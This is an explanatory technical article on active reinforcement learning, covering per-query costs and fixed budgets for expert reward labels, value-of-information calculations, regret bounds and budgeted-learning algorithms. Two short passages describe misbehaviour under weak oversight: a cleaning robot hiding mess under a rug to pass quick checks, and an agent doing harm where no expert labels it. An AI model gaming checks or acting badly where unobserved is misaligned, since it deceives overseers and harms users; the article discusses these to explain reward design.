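# Per-Query Costs and Fixed Budgets for Expert Reward Labels

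## What it means to pay an expert for reward labels

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a computer program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a number that scores each action. A video game provides these numbers for free. In many other tasks they come from a person whose time is scarce, such as a doctor who examines patients to find out whether a treatment worked. The doctor cannot examine everyone, so someone has to choose which results to have judged. In active reinforcement learning the program chooses, and each judgement it requests has a price.

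### Agents, rewards and regret

The agent is the program, and the environment is everything outside it. At each step, the agent receives a description of the environment's current state and takes an action. The environment then returns a reward and a new state. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state, and the agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. The horizon, written T, is the number of decisions over which the agent can use what it learns.

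The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process. It defines a set of states and a set of actions and gives, for each state and action, the probabilities of the next state and the reward. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include everything from the past that affects what happens next. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates the model with a robot that collects empty drink cans. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or return to its base to recharge. Searching finds more cans but drains the battery, and if the battery runs out, the robot has to be rescued and loses the reward for three cans. A good policy therefore has to weigh later rewards against immediate ones.

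A bandit is a simpler problem in which actions earn rewards but do not affect what the agent faces next. The name comes from slot machines, and researchers often call the actions arms. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes clinical trials as one application. The action is the treatment a doctor gives, and the choice for one patient does not affect which patient comes next.

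In most problems of either kind, the agent doesn't initially know the rewards of its actions. A Bayesian agent represents this uncertainty with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible rewards. After each observation, it uses Bayes' rule to update the prior to a posterior, shifting probability towards the hypotheses under which that observation was likely. The agent's regret is the reward it loses compared with always taking the best action, plus any query costs included in the model.

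### Rewards that count without being seen

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward is both the measure of how well the agent has done and the signal from which it learns. The textbook chapter combines both uses in its statement of the agent's goal, which is to maximise the expected sum of a "received scalar signal". The model does not distinguish between earning a reward and observing it.

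When observing a reward takes work, an agent can receive a reward without observing it. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) opens with a medical trial of two treatments. Giving the treatments costs little, but having a doctor assess whether they helped costs £5,000 per patient. After 200 trials, the difference between the two average results is tiny. A standard bandit algorithm can't determine whether the trial should continue, because it decides whether to explore based only on the estimated differences in payoff and doesn't take the £5,000 fee as an input. A patient whom no doctor assesses still recovers or fails to recover, and that outcome matters as much as a recorded one.

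Active reinforcement learning formalizes this situation. In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), the agent chooses an action at each step and decides whether to observe its reward. A query is a request for the expert to reveal that reward, and the answer is a label. If the agent queries, it pays a query cost, c, and sees the label. Otherwise it pays nothing and sees a blank, so its posterior over rewards doesn't change. The reward counts toward the agent's score either way.

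This last rule matters because, if unlabelled actions scored zero, an agent could avoid a bad score by not asking for a label. The best policy might then be to do harm where no expert was looking. Under the actual rule, a harmful action counts against the agent whether or not it is labelled, so by not asking, the agent only loses the chance to learn from its mistake.

Krueger and colleagues simplify the problem further by assuming that the label arrives immediately and that the agent may ask only about its current action, never about past or hypothetical ones. They defend the second assumption for cases where the human can see features of the situation that the agent's state description omits. In their model, only reward labels have a cost. The agent always sees which state follows its action, so it can learn how the environment moves without querying the human, and sometimes it should do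 this first so that it can choose its queries better.

Separating reward from observation also breaks some of the best-known exploration methods. Many algorithms rely on optimism: they give every untested action a high estimate, try the action that looks best, and use the observed reward to correct the estimate. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) shows how this fails in a corridor with a small coin at the near end and a large coin at the far end. Pushing a button makes the coins' values visible but lowers the score. The best policy is to collect the large coin without pushing the button, since the coin adds to the score whether or not the agent sees its value. But an agent that starts without knowing the values can learn this only by pushing the button first. An optimistic agent never pushes it, because it has the same high estimate for both coins and expects the button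 only to lower its score. It collects the small coin, which is nearer, and because it doesn't observe the reward, it keeps the same estimate and makes the same choice however many times it tries. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent would avoid this problem because trying an action reveals its reward.

### Where the problem came from

The idea of choosing which data to have labelled predates its use with rewards. In active learning, an established part of machine learning, an algorithm that is learning to classify examples chooses which ones a person should label next, with the aim of producing an accurate model. In active reinforcement learning, labels are useful only so far as they lead to better actions. *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations* (2014) had already studied a theoretical bandit model in which every observed reward has a cost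 c. That model is less restrictive than the later one because the learner may buy the reward of any number of arms in each round.

AI safety researchers came to the question through the problem of supervising capable systems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a widely read research agenda, has a section on scalable oversight that uses the example of a robot that cleans an office. The designers want the robot to do what a user would approve of after examining the result closely for a few hours, but nobody has hours to spend on every training run. Rewarding the robot based on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, gives it an incentive to hide the mess under the rug.

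*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposes semi-supervised reinforcement learning as one framework for this, drawing heavily on an informal essay by Paul Christiano, one of the paper's authors. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of steps or episodes (complete attempts at the task) but is evaluated on all of them. That fraction might be chosen at random. The paper considers an active version more interesting, in which the agent asks to see the rewards that would help it most and tries to limit both its requests and its training time. The paper does not specify how much cleaner the office must be to justify another request.

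In a 2016 workshop paper, posted more widely in 2020, Krueger and colleagues introduced a model called active reinforcement learning, which combines the agent's rewards and the cost of its queries into a single score. Schulze and Evans built a planning algorithm for this model in 2018. Parisi and colleagues later treated it as a special case of the monitored Markov decision process, a broader framework in which a separate process, the monitor, controls what the agent sees of its rewards. In that framework, an agent might make a reward visible by asking an expert or by walking over to a button. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also covers rewards that the agent may never be able to observe, whereas in active reinforcement learning the agent can always see a reward by paying for it.

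Work on the original question continues, partly because expert judgement is still expensive even though data have become cheap. Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Which Rewards Matter?*, give the example of drug discovery, where a program can propose billions of molecules but confirming that a single one is safe and effective takes weeks of laboratory work and thousands of dollars. They study which labels to choose for a fixed set of recorded data, so the learner doesn't have to reach a state before asking about it. *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025) keeps the price per observation of the 2014 bandit and lets the best arm vary with circumstances the learner can see. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) applies selective labelling to language model training, where high-quality human annotation has become substantially more expensive.

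### What a label is worth

Whether a query is worth making depends on the value of information, which is the expected gain in future task reward from seeing a label, before subtracting the label's cost. Decision theorists distinguish two kinds. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, written for health modelling, defines the expected value of perfect information as the value of learning all the unknown quantities. The expected value of sample information is the expected benefit of collecting one specific set of data, which may be small and noisy. It can't exceed the expected value of perfect information. A label is a sample, so Krueger and colleagues state that an optimal agent queries when the expected value of sample information exceeds the label's cost, c.

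To see where the value of a reward label comes from, consider an agent with 21 steps and two actions. The known action gives a reward of 0.5 every time. The unknown action gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, with equal prior probability. Before any label arrives, both actions have an expected reward of 0.5 per step, so without queries the agent can expect a total of 21 × 0.5 = 10.5 whatever it does.

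Now suppose the agent takes the unknown action at the first step and queries it. The expected reward at that step is still 0.5, so the agent loses no expected reward by trying it. If the label is 1, the agent repeats the unknown action and earns 1 on each of the remaining 20 steps. If the label is 0, it switches to the known action and earns 0.5 on each. The average is 0.75 per step, compared with 0.5 without the label, so over 20 steps the label is worth 5. The table gives the total reward for each way of playing, before any query cost.

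| Way of playing | Unknown action pays 1 | Unknown action pays 0 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known action throughout | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Unknown action throughout, no query | 21 | 0 | 10.5 |
| Unknown action first, with one query | 21 | 10 | 15.5 |
| Best action known from the start | 21 | 10.5 | 15.75 |

An agent in the second row that faces the good version of the unknown action collects the full 21 without ever learning that the action is good. The last row gives the value of perfect information, 15.75 − 10.5 = 5.25. The label is worth 0.25 less because it arrives only after the agent has spent one step on the unknown action, which in the bad case yields 0 instead of the known action's 0.5. Regret is measured against the last row, so an agent that never queries has an expected regret of 5.25, and an agent that queries once has 0.25 + c. Querying once is therefore better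 than never querying if c is below 5. In ordinary reinforcement learning, c is zero and the agent gets the benefit of the label just by trying the action.

The label in this example has value only because one of its two possible answers would make the agent return to the known action. If no answer could change a later choice, the label is worthless, however uncertain the reward is. Krueger and colleagues give the example of the opening position in chess. Every game passes through it exactly once, so a reward for reaching it cannot favour one policy over another. Schulze and Evans build a small environment on the same principle, in which a run of forced moves leads to a single fork. The agent should query only at the fork, even if it has no idea what rewards the forced moves give. When they put the fork at the start, every later reward affects which branch the agent should take, so it should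 query everywhere.

The example is unusually simple because a single label reveals the unknown action's reward. Suppose instead that the unknown action gives a reward of 1 with a probability of either 0.8 or 0.2, each equally likely, and 0 otherwise. A first label of 1 raises the probability of the better version to 0.8 and the action's expected reward to 0.68. After a label of 0, the agent returns to the known action, with its reward of 0.5. One label therefore adds an expected 0.09 per remaining step, or 1.8 over 20 steps, while learning the true probability would add 0.15 per step, or 3.

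Noise can also make querying look worthless. Suppose the known action gives a reward of 0.7 in this noisy version. Even a favourable first label leaves the unknown action's expected reward at 0.68, so no single label changes the agent's choice, and each label valued by itself is worth nothing. But two favourable labels raise the expected reward to about 0.76, and over a long enough horizon, the gains from occasionally switching make up for the reward the agent gives up while trying the unknown action. Krueger and colleagues warn that an agent that considers only the next label stops querying too early. The value of a query has to include the value of the later queries it makes worthwhile.

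The same reasoning applies to the trial, where each evaluation costs £5,000. After 200 patients, the two treatments look almost alike. If they are, choosing the wrong one does little harm, and one more result is unlikely to change the doctors' choice. Another evaluation is worth paying for only if the expected improvement for all future patients, counting any evaluations that may follow, is worth more than its price. That might be true with a million patients left, but almost certainly isn't with only a handful.

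Such a problem can represent the expert's scarcity in two ways. A query cost subtracts an amount c, in units of task reward, from the agent's score each time the agent asks for a label. A budget limits how many times the agent may ask but subtracts nothing from the score, as Efroni, Merlis and colleagues (2021) do in *Confidence-Budget Matching for Sequential Budgeted Learning*.

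## Charging a cost for each query

In the per-query model, the agent makes two choices at each step t. It takes an action, which earns a reward rₜ, and it sets qₜ to 1 if it asks for the label or to 0 if it doesn't. Its score over T steps is

score = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) − c × (q₁ + q₂ + … + q_T).

The first sum includes every reward, whether or not the agent sees it. The second sum is the number of queries, N, so the expected score is the expected total reward minus c × E[N], where E[N] is the average of N over many runs. Schulze and Evans assume that the agent knows c and T from the start, but it doesn't know the rewards and may not know where its actions lead.

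The agent decides whether to query before it sees the reward or the next state. It can take each action with or without a query, so a problem with K actions has 2K options at each step. Querying lowers the score for that step by c, so it can be worthwhile only if it leads to better choices later. Some standard learning algorithms don't account for those later gains and never query. Every query has the same cost, and the model doesn't limit the number of queries in a run.

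### Which assumptions real experts break

The simplest version of the model has a constant, known cost, but expert time rarely fits that assumption. In *Cost-Sensitive Active Learning for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (2018), the time radiologists needed to label a brain scan varied by three orders of magnitude, as if one scan took ten seconds and another almost three hours. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (2021) reports that real annotators also often differ from one another in how much time they need. With a constant c, the agent asks too rarely about quick cases and too often about slow ones.

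This assumption is the easiest to fix, because the cost can depend on the action and the agent can estimate it in advance. The brain-scan researchers predicted labelling time from the length of the bleeding's outline and the number of separate bleeding regions, and found that 61 examples were enough to fit the formula.

The model also assumes that answers arrive immediately. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that keeping a person on call is costly, and suggest a query cost that varies with the situation. A varying cost doesn't help when the agent acts much faster than the person can judge. For *GDPval* (2025), an evaluation of AI models on professional work, experts took over an hour on average to grade each comparison. An agent that acts once a second would take more than 3,600 actions while waiting for such an answer.

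Restricting queries to the current action, by contrast, is too strict, because an expert with good records can often judge an old action. Chaudhari and colleagues, who work with recorded data, do not impose this restriction.

Charging a cost for each query also assumes that an expert is always available at the stated price. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of human supervisors who are never there in the evening. Its algorithm explores for a while, then assumes the worst about any reward it has never observed. Another assumption is that the label is the true reward, perhaps with some random noise. The experts in *GDPval* agreed with one another only 71% of the time. If such disagreements are random, the agent needs more labels to reach the same confidence, but if the experts share a bias, more labels only make the agent more confident in the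 wrong answer.

### Very cheap and very expensive labels

When c is zero, querying has no penalty and the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning. When c is small but positive, an optimal agent skips some labels, such as the one for its last action, which it has no time to use. But an ordinary algorithm that queries at every step is still a sensible choice as long as its total query cost, c × T, is small compared with the rewards at stake.

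When c is large, the agent never queries. It takes whatever looks best under its prior, and if the prior is wrong, nothing corrects it. In the earlier example with 21 steps, the agent never queries once c exceeds 5, the value of the one useful label.

Whether a given c is large depends on the horizon. Schulze and Evans tested a bandit with two arms, which gave a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, at a query cost of 0.5. With very few trials, the optimal agent chooses an arm at random without querying, but with 12 trials it queries because it has enough trials left to recover the cost. Between the two extremes, the agent has to select its queries, and its worst-case regret in a bandit grows roughly with the cube root of c.

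### Moving every query to the front

In a stationary bandit, where each action's reward distribution never changes, the agent can make all its queries first. In *The Price of Knowledge*, Schur, Lago and Fiez prove that for any policy, there is one with the same expected regret that queries at every step up to some point, then repeats a single action without querying.

Their proof constructs A′ from a simulated copy of A. The policy A′ goes through the copy's T steps in order:

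1. If the copy queries an action, A′ takes that action in the real environment, pays for the label and feeds the label to the copy.
2. If the copy takes an action without querying, A′ uses no real step. It adds the action to a list and feeds the copy a blank.
3. After the copy's last step, A′ has used N real steps, one for each query. It has T − N steps left, and the list contains T − N actions. It picks one entry from the list at random and takes that action on every remaining step.

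The copy receives the same information that A would have received, because the skipped unlabelled steps provide no information and a label has the same distribution whether the agent requests it at step 3 or step 30. The queried steps therefore have the same expected rewards and costs under both policies. On each remaining step, the expected reward of A′ is the average over the list. Multiplying that average by T − N gives the list's total, which is what A would have earned on its unlabelled steps.

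Suppose A runs for ten steps. It queries action 1 and repeats it three times, then queries action 2 and repeats it five times, with no queries on the repeats. A′ queries both actions in the first two steps. Its list has three entries for action 1 and five for action 2, so it commits to action 1 with probability 3/8 and to action 2 with probability 5/8. If the actions' average rewards are μ₁ and μ₂, the expected reward of A′ over the last eight steps is 8 × (3/8 μ₁ + 5/8 μ₂) = 3μ₁ + 5μ₂, the same as A's over its eight unlabelled steps.

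A Bayesian agent can usually improve on the random draw. By the third step it has both labels and can commit to the action with the higher expected reward, whereas A took action 1 three times before it knew anything about action 2. Krueger and colleagues had already given a shorter argument for querying first. An agent that delays a query knows no more at the next step and has less time to use the label, so waiting can only lower the label's value. The proof by Schur and colleagues needs no prior and allows different costs for different actions.

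The result doesn't fix the number of queries in advance, since the labels can determine when the agent stops querying. It also holds only on average. A′ commits all its remaining steps to one action, so its score can vary more from run to run than A's.

### When queries cannot all come first

The construction requires that A′ can take any action at any time, but an agent that moves between states often has to pass through several before reaching the one it wants to ask about. Schulze and Evans tested their planning algorithm in an environment where each episode had two forced moves followed by a choice. The probability of a query was zero at the forced moves and positive at the choice, so queried and unqueried steps alternated, as they would for an optimal agent.

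The argument still works for whole episodes if the agent knows exactly where each action leads, because A′ can play the episodes that contain queries first and then repeat one path. It fails if the agent doesn't know this, because the agent learns where actions lead from unlabelled steps, and the best plan may start with some of them.

The argument also fails when rewards change, because old labels go out of date. *Approximation Algorithms for Restless Bandit Problems* (2007) studies arms that switch between a good and a bad state whether or not anyone plays them. The player collects rewards without seeing them and can pay to check an arm's current state. Suppose an arm switches with probability 0.1 at each step and a check finds it in the good state. The probability that it is still good is 0.9 after one step, about 0.66 after five and about 0.55 after ten, which is little better than a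 guess. A check that was worth its cost may therefore soon be worth repeating, and a player who made all the checks at the start would spend most of the run guessing.

Li and Li (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, where rewards drift and the number of queries is fixed. If the gap between queries is long, the chosen arm can become a poor one undetected, so their algorithm adds queries whenever it has made fewer than even spacing would have produced by that point.

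### A limit on expected spending

However the agent times its queries, there is a limit to what it should expect to spend on them. Let V₀ be the highest expected total reward an agent can achieve without querying, and let V₁ be the expected total for an agent that learns all the unknown quantities at the start. The expected value of perfect information, or EVPI, is V₁ − V₀. Now let R be the total reward of an optimal agent that pays c per query. Two facts give the limit:

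- The agent could have chosen never to query, so its expected score is at least V₀. That means E[R] − c × E[N] ≥ V₀.
- No set of labels is better than complete knowledge from the start, so E[R] ≤ V₁.

Rearranging the first and applying the second gives c × E[N] ≤ E[R] − V₀ ≤ EVPI, and therefore

E[N] ≤ EVPI / c.

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) prove this bound in *Selecting Computations* for an agent that buys evidence and then makes a single choice. The same reasoning applies to an agent that acts T times, provided EVPI includes the gains over all T steps. If knowing for certain which of two treatments is better were worth £500,000 to future patients, a trial paying £5,000 per evaluation should use no more than 100 evaluations on average.

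The bound can be far above the actual number of queries. In the example with 21 steps, EVPI is 5.25, so at c = 1 the bound is 5.25 queries, but the optimal agent makes one and then knows everything it needs.

The bound also applies only to the average, so a single run can exceed it. In an example from Hay and colleagues, a known arm succeeds half the time, and an unknown arm's success probability is equally likely to be 1/3 or 2/3. The agent can test the unknown arm as often as it likes, at c per test, before choosing one arm. At c = 0.008, the optimal agent keeps testing until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two. EVPI is 1/12, so the bound is about 10.4 tests, while the true average is 3.6. But whenever the counts are level, there is a 4/9 chance that they will be level again after two more tests. (Hay and colleagues give this chance as 1/3, but one success and one failure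 can come in either order, and each order has probability 2/9.) About 3 runs in 10,000 therefore go beyond 20 tests, and there is no upper limit on how many tests a run can take.

The derivation assumes an optimal agent, but optimal behaviour is usually impractical to compute. In *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization*, Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) prove a similar bound for a rule that is practical to compute. They study how to find a good setting for a system, such as a machine learning program, by testing a few settings at a cost. Their rule is to stop testing when no untested setting has an expected improvement greater than its cost.

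The first test is compulsory and costs C. Let U be the expected gap between the result of that test and the best possible result. Each later test has an expected improvement at least as large as its cost, and the improvements together can't exceed the gap, so the expected total cost is at most U + C. With a constant cost c per test, this becomes E[N] ≤ U/c + 1, where U corresponds to EVPI and the 1 counts the compulsory first test. This bound on the average also implies that at least 90% of runs use no more than 10(U/c + 1) tests.

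Because the rule looks only one test ahead, it can stop too early. Hay and colleagues prove that, in their setting, it never continues when the optimal agent would stop. The proof by Xie and colleagues also depends on how the program chooses what to test next. On machine learning benchmarks, the rule stopped before a cap of 200 tests in 584 of 600 runs with the two selection methods that the proof covers, but it often ran to the cap with two other methods.

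### Rewards that are not worth any price

Some labels are not worth querying, however small the query cost c is. In the environment Schulze and Evans call Late Fork, the agent makes a series of forced moves and then a single choice between two actions. Let F be the total reward from the forced moves. The agent earns F + r₁ if it takes the first action and F + r₂ if it takes the second. The difference is r₁ − r₂ whatever F is, so an optimal agent doesn't query the rewards for the forced moves.

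In Early Fork, the agent chooses a branch first. Its later moves are forced too, but it can avoid the rewards on either branch by taking the other, so no reward is common to every policy and every label can matter.

Skipping queries on forced moves saves a limited amount. With four forced moves and c = 0.5, labelling each of them once costs 2, out of a maximum total reward of 30 over 30 episodes. In that version of Late Fork, Schulze and Evans's planning algorithm scored 28.2 on average, against 26.1 for a simple rule that queries every action on its first few visits. Over 50 episodes the simple rule scored higher, with 46.3 against 45.2. It incurred the cost of its useless labels only once, near the start, while the planner had to search a longer future with the same amount of computation.

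Krueger and colleagues found that algorithms that estimated the value of each reward separately did best in a similar environment where only the last two states were worth querying. In a plain chain of states with a reward only at the end, the same algorithms queried too much and did worse than methods that chose a single number of queries to use for all actions.

An agent can safely ignore a forced reward only if two conditions hold. First, it must be unable to decline the whole episode, because otherwise F would help it decide whether to take part. Second, the forced rewards must carry no information about the avoidable ones. If an expert judges both by the same standard, a label on a forced move may help the agent predict the rewards at the fork, and could even be the cheaper way to learn about them. Schur and colleagues found this effect in simulated bandits where similar actions had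 similar rewards. Their algorithm learned about expensive actions by querying similar, cheaper ones, and its regret hardly rose as the highest query cost increased.

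## Fixing a budget of queries

Setting a per-query cost requires someone to express the expert's time in units of task reward, which can be hard. Efroni and colleagues give the example of a recommendation system that annoys its users a little whenever it asks for a rating. There is no clear way to convert that annoyance into reward, so it is easier to set a limit, such as ten requests per user. The agent then maximises its total reward while keeping the number of queries, N, within the limit.

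### Three kinds of limit

The form of the limit depends on what the expert has agreed to.

- A hard budget requires N ≤ B in every run. It suits a doctor who will examine 50 patients and no more.
- An average budget requires E[N] ≤ B, so some runs may exceed B if others stay below it. It suits a hospital that runs hundreds of similar trials and draws on one pool of doctors.
- A budget released over time requires that the queries made up to step t never exceed B(t), which grows during the run. It suits a doctor who offers two hours a week and lets unused hours carry over.

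Every policy that keeps to a hard budget of B queries also keeps to an average budget of B, so the best policy under the average budget earns at least as much reward as the best policy under the hard one. But an average budget doesn't limit the number of queries in any single run. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) compares this to planning a car journey around expected fuel, when the car needs actual fuel at every point on the road. The paper proves that the best policy under an average limit can exceed a hard limit by any amount.

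### The remaining budget as part of the state

Under a hard budget, using a query now means having one fewer later. Suppose the agent has b queries left and has chosen its next action. Let V(b) be the highest expected reward it can earn from later steps if it doesn't query now, and let V(b − 1) be the same quantity if it had one query fewer but the same knowledge. Let W be the expected reward from later steps if it does query, which leaves it with a label and b − 1 queries.

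Querying is better when W > V(b). Subtracting V(b − 1) from both sides gives

W − V(b − 1) > V(b) − V(b − 1).

The left side is the value of the label, since it compares two agents with b − 1 queries left, only one of which has seen the label. The right side is the value of saving the query. The per-query model uses the constant c in place of the right side. With a fixed budget, the right side depends on how many queries and steps are left and on what the agent already knows, so the agent has to keep track of its remaining queries, just as the can-collecting robot has to keep track of its battery.

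The label's value can also depend on b. In the earlier noisy example with a known reward of 0.7, the agent needed two favourable labels before it would switch. A label is therefore worthless to an agent with one query left, but may be worth requesting if the agent has two.

McMahan and Zhu study the general problem of an agent whose actions have costs and whose total cost must never exceed a budget, which they call an anytime constraint. A policy that ignores what it has already spent can do arbitrarily badly, because it must either act too cautiously or risk exceeding the budget. They add the total spent so far to the state and remove any action that could exceed the budget. This gives an ordinary Markov decision process, which standard planning or learning methods can solve.

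If every query uses one unit of the budget, the total spent is a whole number from 0 to B, so tracking it multiplies the number of states by at most B + 1. If costs vary, as with brain scans that take anywhere from seconds to hours to label, the number of possible totals can double with every step. The problem then becomes as hard as the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. No known algorithm solves every knapsack problem quickly.

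Rounding the costs makes the problem manageable. In McMahan and Zhu's experiments, the exact method took about a minute for 15 steps with random costs, whereas a version that rounded costs down handled 100 steps in about two seconds. Rounding down can let the agent overspend, by at most 10% in that test. To avoid overspending, a planner can give the algorithm a smaller budget, at the risk of losing some reward.

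### One query for two episodes

A small example shows how the worth of saving a query changes. An agent has one query to use across two episodes, each of which offers one label. The label's value is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, independently of the other label's value. In each episode, the agent sees the value of that episode's label before deciding whether to request it.

In the second episode, a saved query has no further use, so the agent should query whatever the label is worth. Its threshold is 0, and it gains 1/2 on average. In the first episode, saving the query is therefore worth 1/2, and the agent should query only if the label is worth more than that. This happens half the time, and the label is then worth 3/4 on average. In the other half of cases, the agent keeps the query and gains an average of 1/2 in the second episode. The expected value is

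1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/8.

With three episodes and one query, an agent that saves its query in the first episode faces the two-episode problem, which is worth 5/8, so its first threshold is 5/8. The same calculation, worked backwards from the last episode, gives the thresholds for other cases.

| Episodes left, including this one | Threshold with 1 query left | Threshold with 2 queries left |
|---|---|---|
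| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | 5/8 | 3/8 |
| 4 | about 0.70 | 1/2 |

The threshold rises with the number of episodes left, because the agent has more chances to use a saved query on a valuable label. It falls when the agent has more queries, because the agent will use an extra query on a less valuable label.

If the agent has an average budget of one query over the two episodes, the best policy uses a threshold of 1/2 in both, the same as it would with a per-query cost of 1/2. The agent queries in each episode with probability 1/2, so it makes one query on average. Each episode contributes 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, for a total of 3/4.

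The average budget gives a better result than the hard budget would even with perfect foresight. An agent that saw both values in advance but could make only one query would pick the larger value, which averages 2/3. Under the average budget, the agent makes two queries in the quarter of runs where both labels are valuable and none in the quarter where neither is.

### Easy problems and difficult problems

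With a threshold of 0 in the last episode, the agent will use its last query on a label worth only 0.01. This is optimal under a hard budget because an unused query adds nothing to the score. The agent has no reason to save the expert's time, even if the expert would value it far more than 0.01.

A hard budget therefore works poorly when some runs need more labels than others. The agent described earlier tests an arm with a success probability of either 1/3 or 2/3, then chooses between it and an arm that succeeds half the time. At a cost of 0.008 per test, the optimal agent stops when the numbers of successes and failures differ by two, which takes 3.6 tests on average. Suppose a hard budget of four tests replaces this cost.

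In 5 runs out of 9, the first two tests agree. The other two can at most bring the counts level, which would make both arms look equally good, so the agent loses nothing by keeping its earlier choice. Those last two tests are worthless, but nothing in the agent's objective discourages it from making them. In another 16 runs out of 81, or about 20%, the first two tests disagree and so do the last two, which leaves the counts level. The agent then knows no more than it did at the start and has to guess, even though further tests would have been worth more than 0.008 each. The hard budget therefore leads the agent to make too many tests on the easy runs and too few on the difficult ones.

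### Picking a winner after a fixed number of trials

Computer scientists have studied hard budgets for two decades under the name of budgeted learning. *Active Model Selection* (Madani, Lizotte and Greiner, 2012; first presented in 2004) describes the problem in terms of coins. The learner has several coins with unknown probabilities of heads and may flip them b times in total, choosing which coin to flip next after seeing the earlier results. The flips earn nothing. The learner then picks one coin, aiming for the highest possible probability of heads. A real example is choosing one diagnostic test for all future patients after a limited number of trials.

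With only one flip left, it can be best to flip the coin that looks worse and is less uncertain. Suppose every probability of heads is equally likely at first for each of two coins. Coin 1 has since come up tails once, so its expected probability of heads is 1/3. Coin 2 has come up tails twice, so its expected probability is 1/4. Coin 1 looks better and is more uncertain, but the learner should flip coin 2. Flipping coin 1 can't give the learner a reason to switch, because even tails would only lower that coin to 1/4, tying it with coin 2. Flipping coin 2 has a 1/4 chance of heads, which would raise that coin to 2/5 and put it ahead of coin 1. The final choice then has an expected probability of heads of 1/4 × 2/5 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 0.35, compared with 0.333 after flipping coin 1.

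Madani and colleagues also show that no score computed for each coin separately can always identify the best flip. In one of their examples, the learner has one flip and should use it on the first of two coins. Adding a third coin, which becomes the favourite, makes the second coin the better one to flip, although the first two are unchanged. An exact solution has to consider complete strategies, and with 10 coins and 10 flips there are 10¹⁰²³ of them. The problem is NP-hard when coins have different costs.

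Simple rules vary greatly in quality. A greedy learner, which values each flip as if it were the last, goes wrong as soon as one coin comes up heads. No single flip can then improve its expected result, so it chooses flips arbitrarily. A rule called Biased-Robin keeps flipping a coin until it comes up tails and then moves to the next. In simulations with up to 10 identical-looking coins and 10 flips, this rule came very close to the optimum. Its choices do not depend on the remaining budget, though the optimal strategy departs from its pattern when few flips are left.

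These results come from simulations, but *Budgeted Bayesian Bandits for Future Utilization* (Guha, 2026) gives a guarantee for flips of equal cost. Its algorithm first requires the budget to hold only on average, which lets it plan for each coin separately. It then carries out the plans one after another, starting with those that have the highest expected return for the resources they use, until a plan selects its coin or the flips run out. The chosen coin's expected probability of heads is at least 43% of what the best possible strategy would achieve. A second algorithm approaches 63% when the budget is large compared with the logarithm of the number of coins and the achievable result is not close to zero.

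### Matching queries to a growing budget

When a budget arrives gradually, the agent also has to decide whether to use each query as soon as it becomes available. Efroni and colleagues first test the greedy strategy of querying whenever the budget allows. If the situations the agent faces are random and the release schedule is fixed beforehand, this strategy works about as well as any method can.

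The greedy approach fails when the arrival of budget is linked to the situations the agent faces. In a medical trial with adults and children, for example, a sponsor might fund one more assessment each time an adult enrols. A greedy agent immediately spends each new query on that adult, so it has none left when a child arrives and never learns which treatment works for children. Efroni and colleagues prove that in a problem of this form the greedy agent can lose at least T/4 in reward over T rounds, for any T.

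Their alternative, Confidence-Budget Matching, makes the agent save queries. The agent keeps a confidence interval for each action's average reward, a range that very probably contains the true average, and takes the action whose interval has the highest upper end. It queries only if that action's interval is at least as wide as α/√B(t), where α is a constant apart from a slowly growing logarithmic factor.

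In a bandit with A actions, α is roughly proportional to √A. After n labels, an action's interval is roughly 1/√n wide. The agent therefore queries when 1/√n is larger than √(A/B(t)), that is, when n is smaller than B(t)/A. Each action can use an equal share of the budget released so far, and these shares add up to B(t), so the total can't exceed the budget. With 4 actions and 100 queries released, the agent stops labelling an action after about 25 labels. In the trial, the agent would soon stop labelling adults and could use the saved queries for children.

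For queries that each use one unit of budget, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the expected regret of this method is at most

√(AT) + √A × (1/√B(1) + 1/√B(2) + … + 1/√B(T)).

The first term is the usual regret from learning in a bandit where every reward is visible. The second is the extra regret from the limited budget, which equals T√(A/B) if all B queries are available from the start. With 4 actions, a million rounds and 10,000 queries, the first term is 2,000 and the second is 20,000. Quadrupling the budget to 40,000 queries halves the second term.

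The formula also depends on when the queries arrive. If the same 10,000 queries arrive steadily, one every 100 rounds, the second term is about 40,000, twice its value when they are all available at the start. If they arrive only at the end of the run, they are almost useless, and the regret grows in proportion to T.

Efroni and colleagues prove that no method can improve on T√(A/B) by more than a constant factor across all bandits, even if it only has to meet the budget on average. The theorem describes the growth of worst-case regret only up to a constant factor, so it is consistent with the two-episode example, where the average budget yielded 20% more than the hard budget (3/4 versus 5/8).

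In reinforcement learning with episodes of H steps, one label per episode is enough to achieve the same worst-case growth in regret as labelling all H steps. The rule of choosing labels by interval width has a weakness, because the width measures how uncertain a reward is, not whether the label could change a decision. In Schulze and Evans's Late Fork environment, an agent following this rule would label the forced moves as well as the fork.

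### Choosing which recorded steps to label

Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, try to use a hard query budget for the labels that matter for decisions. Like the earlier work by Chaudhari and colleagues, their method starts with a fixed set of recorded steps without rewards. It uses the labels it obtains to train a reward model, which predicts the rewards of the unlabelled steps.

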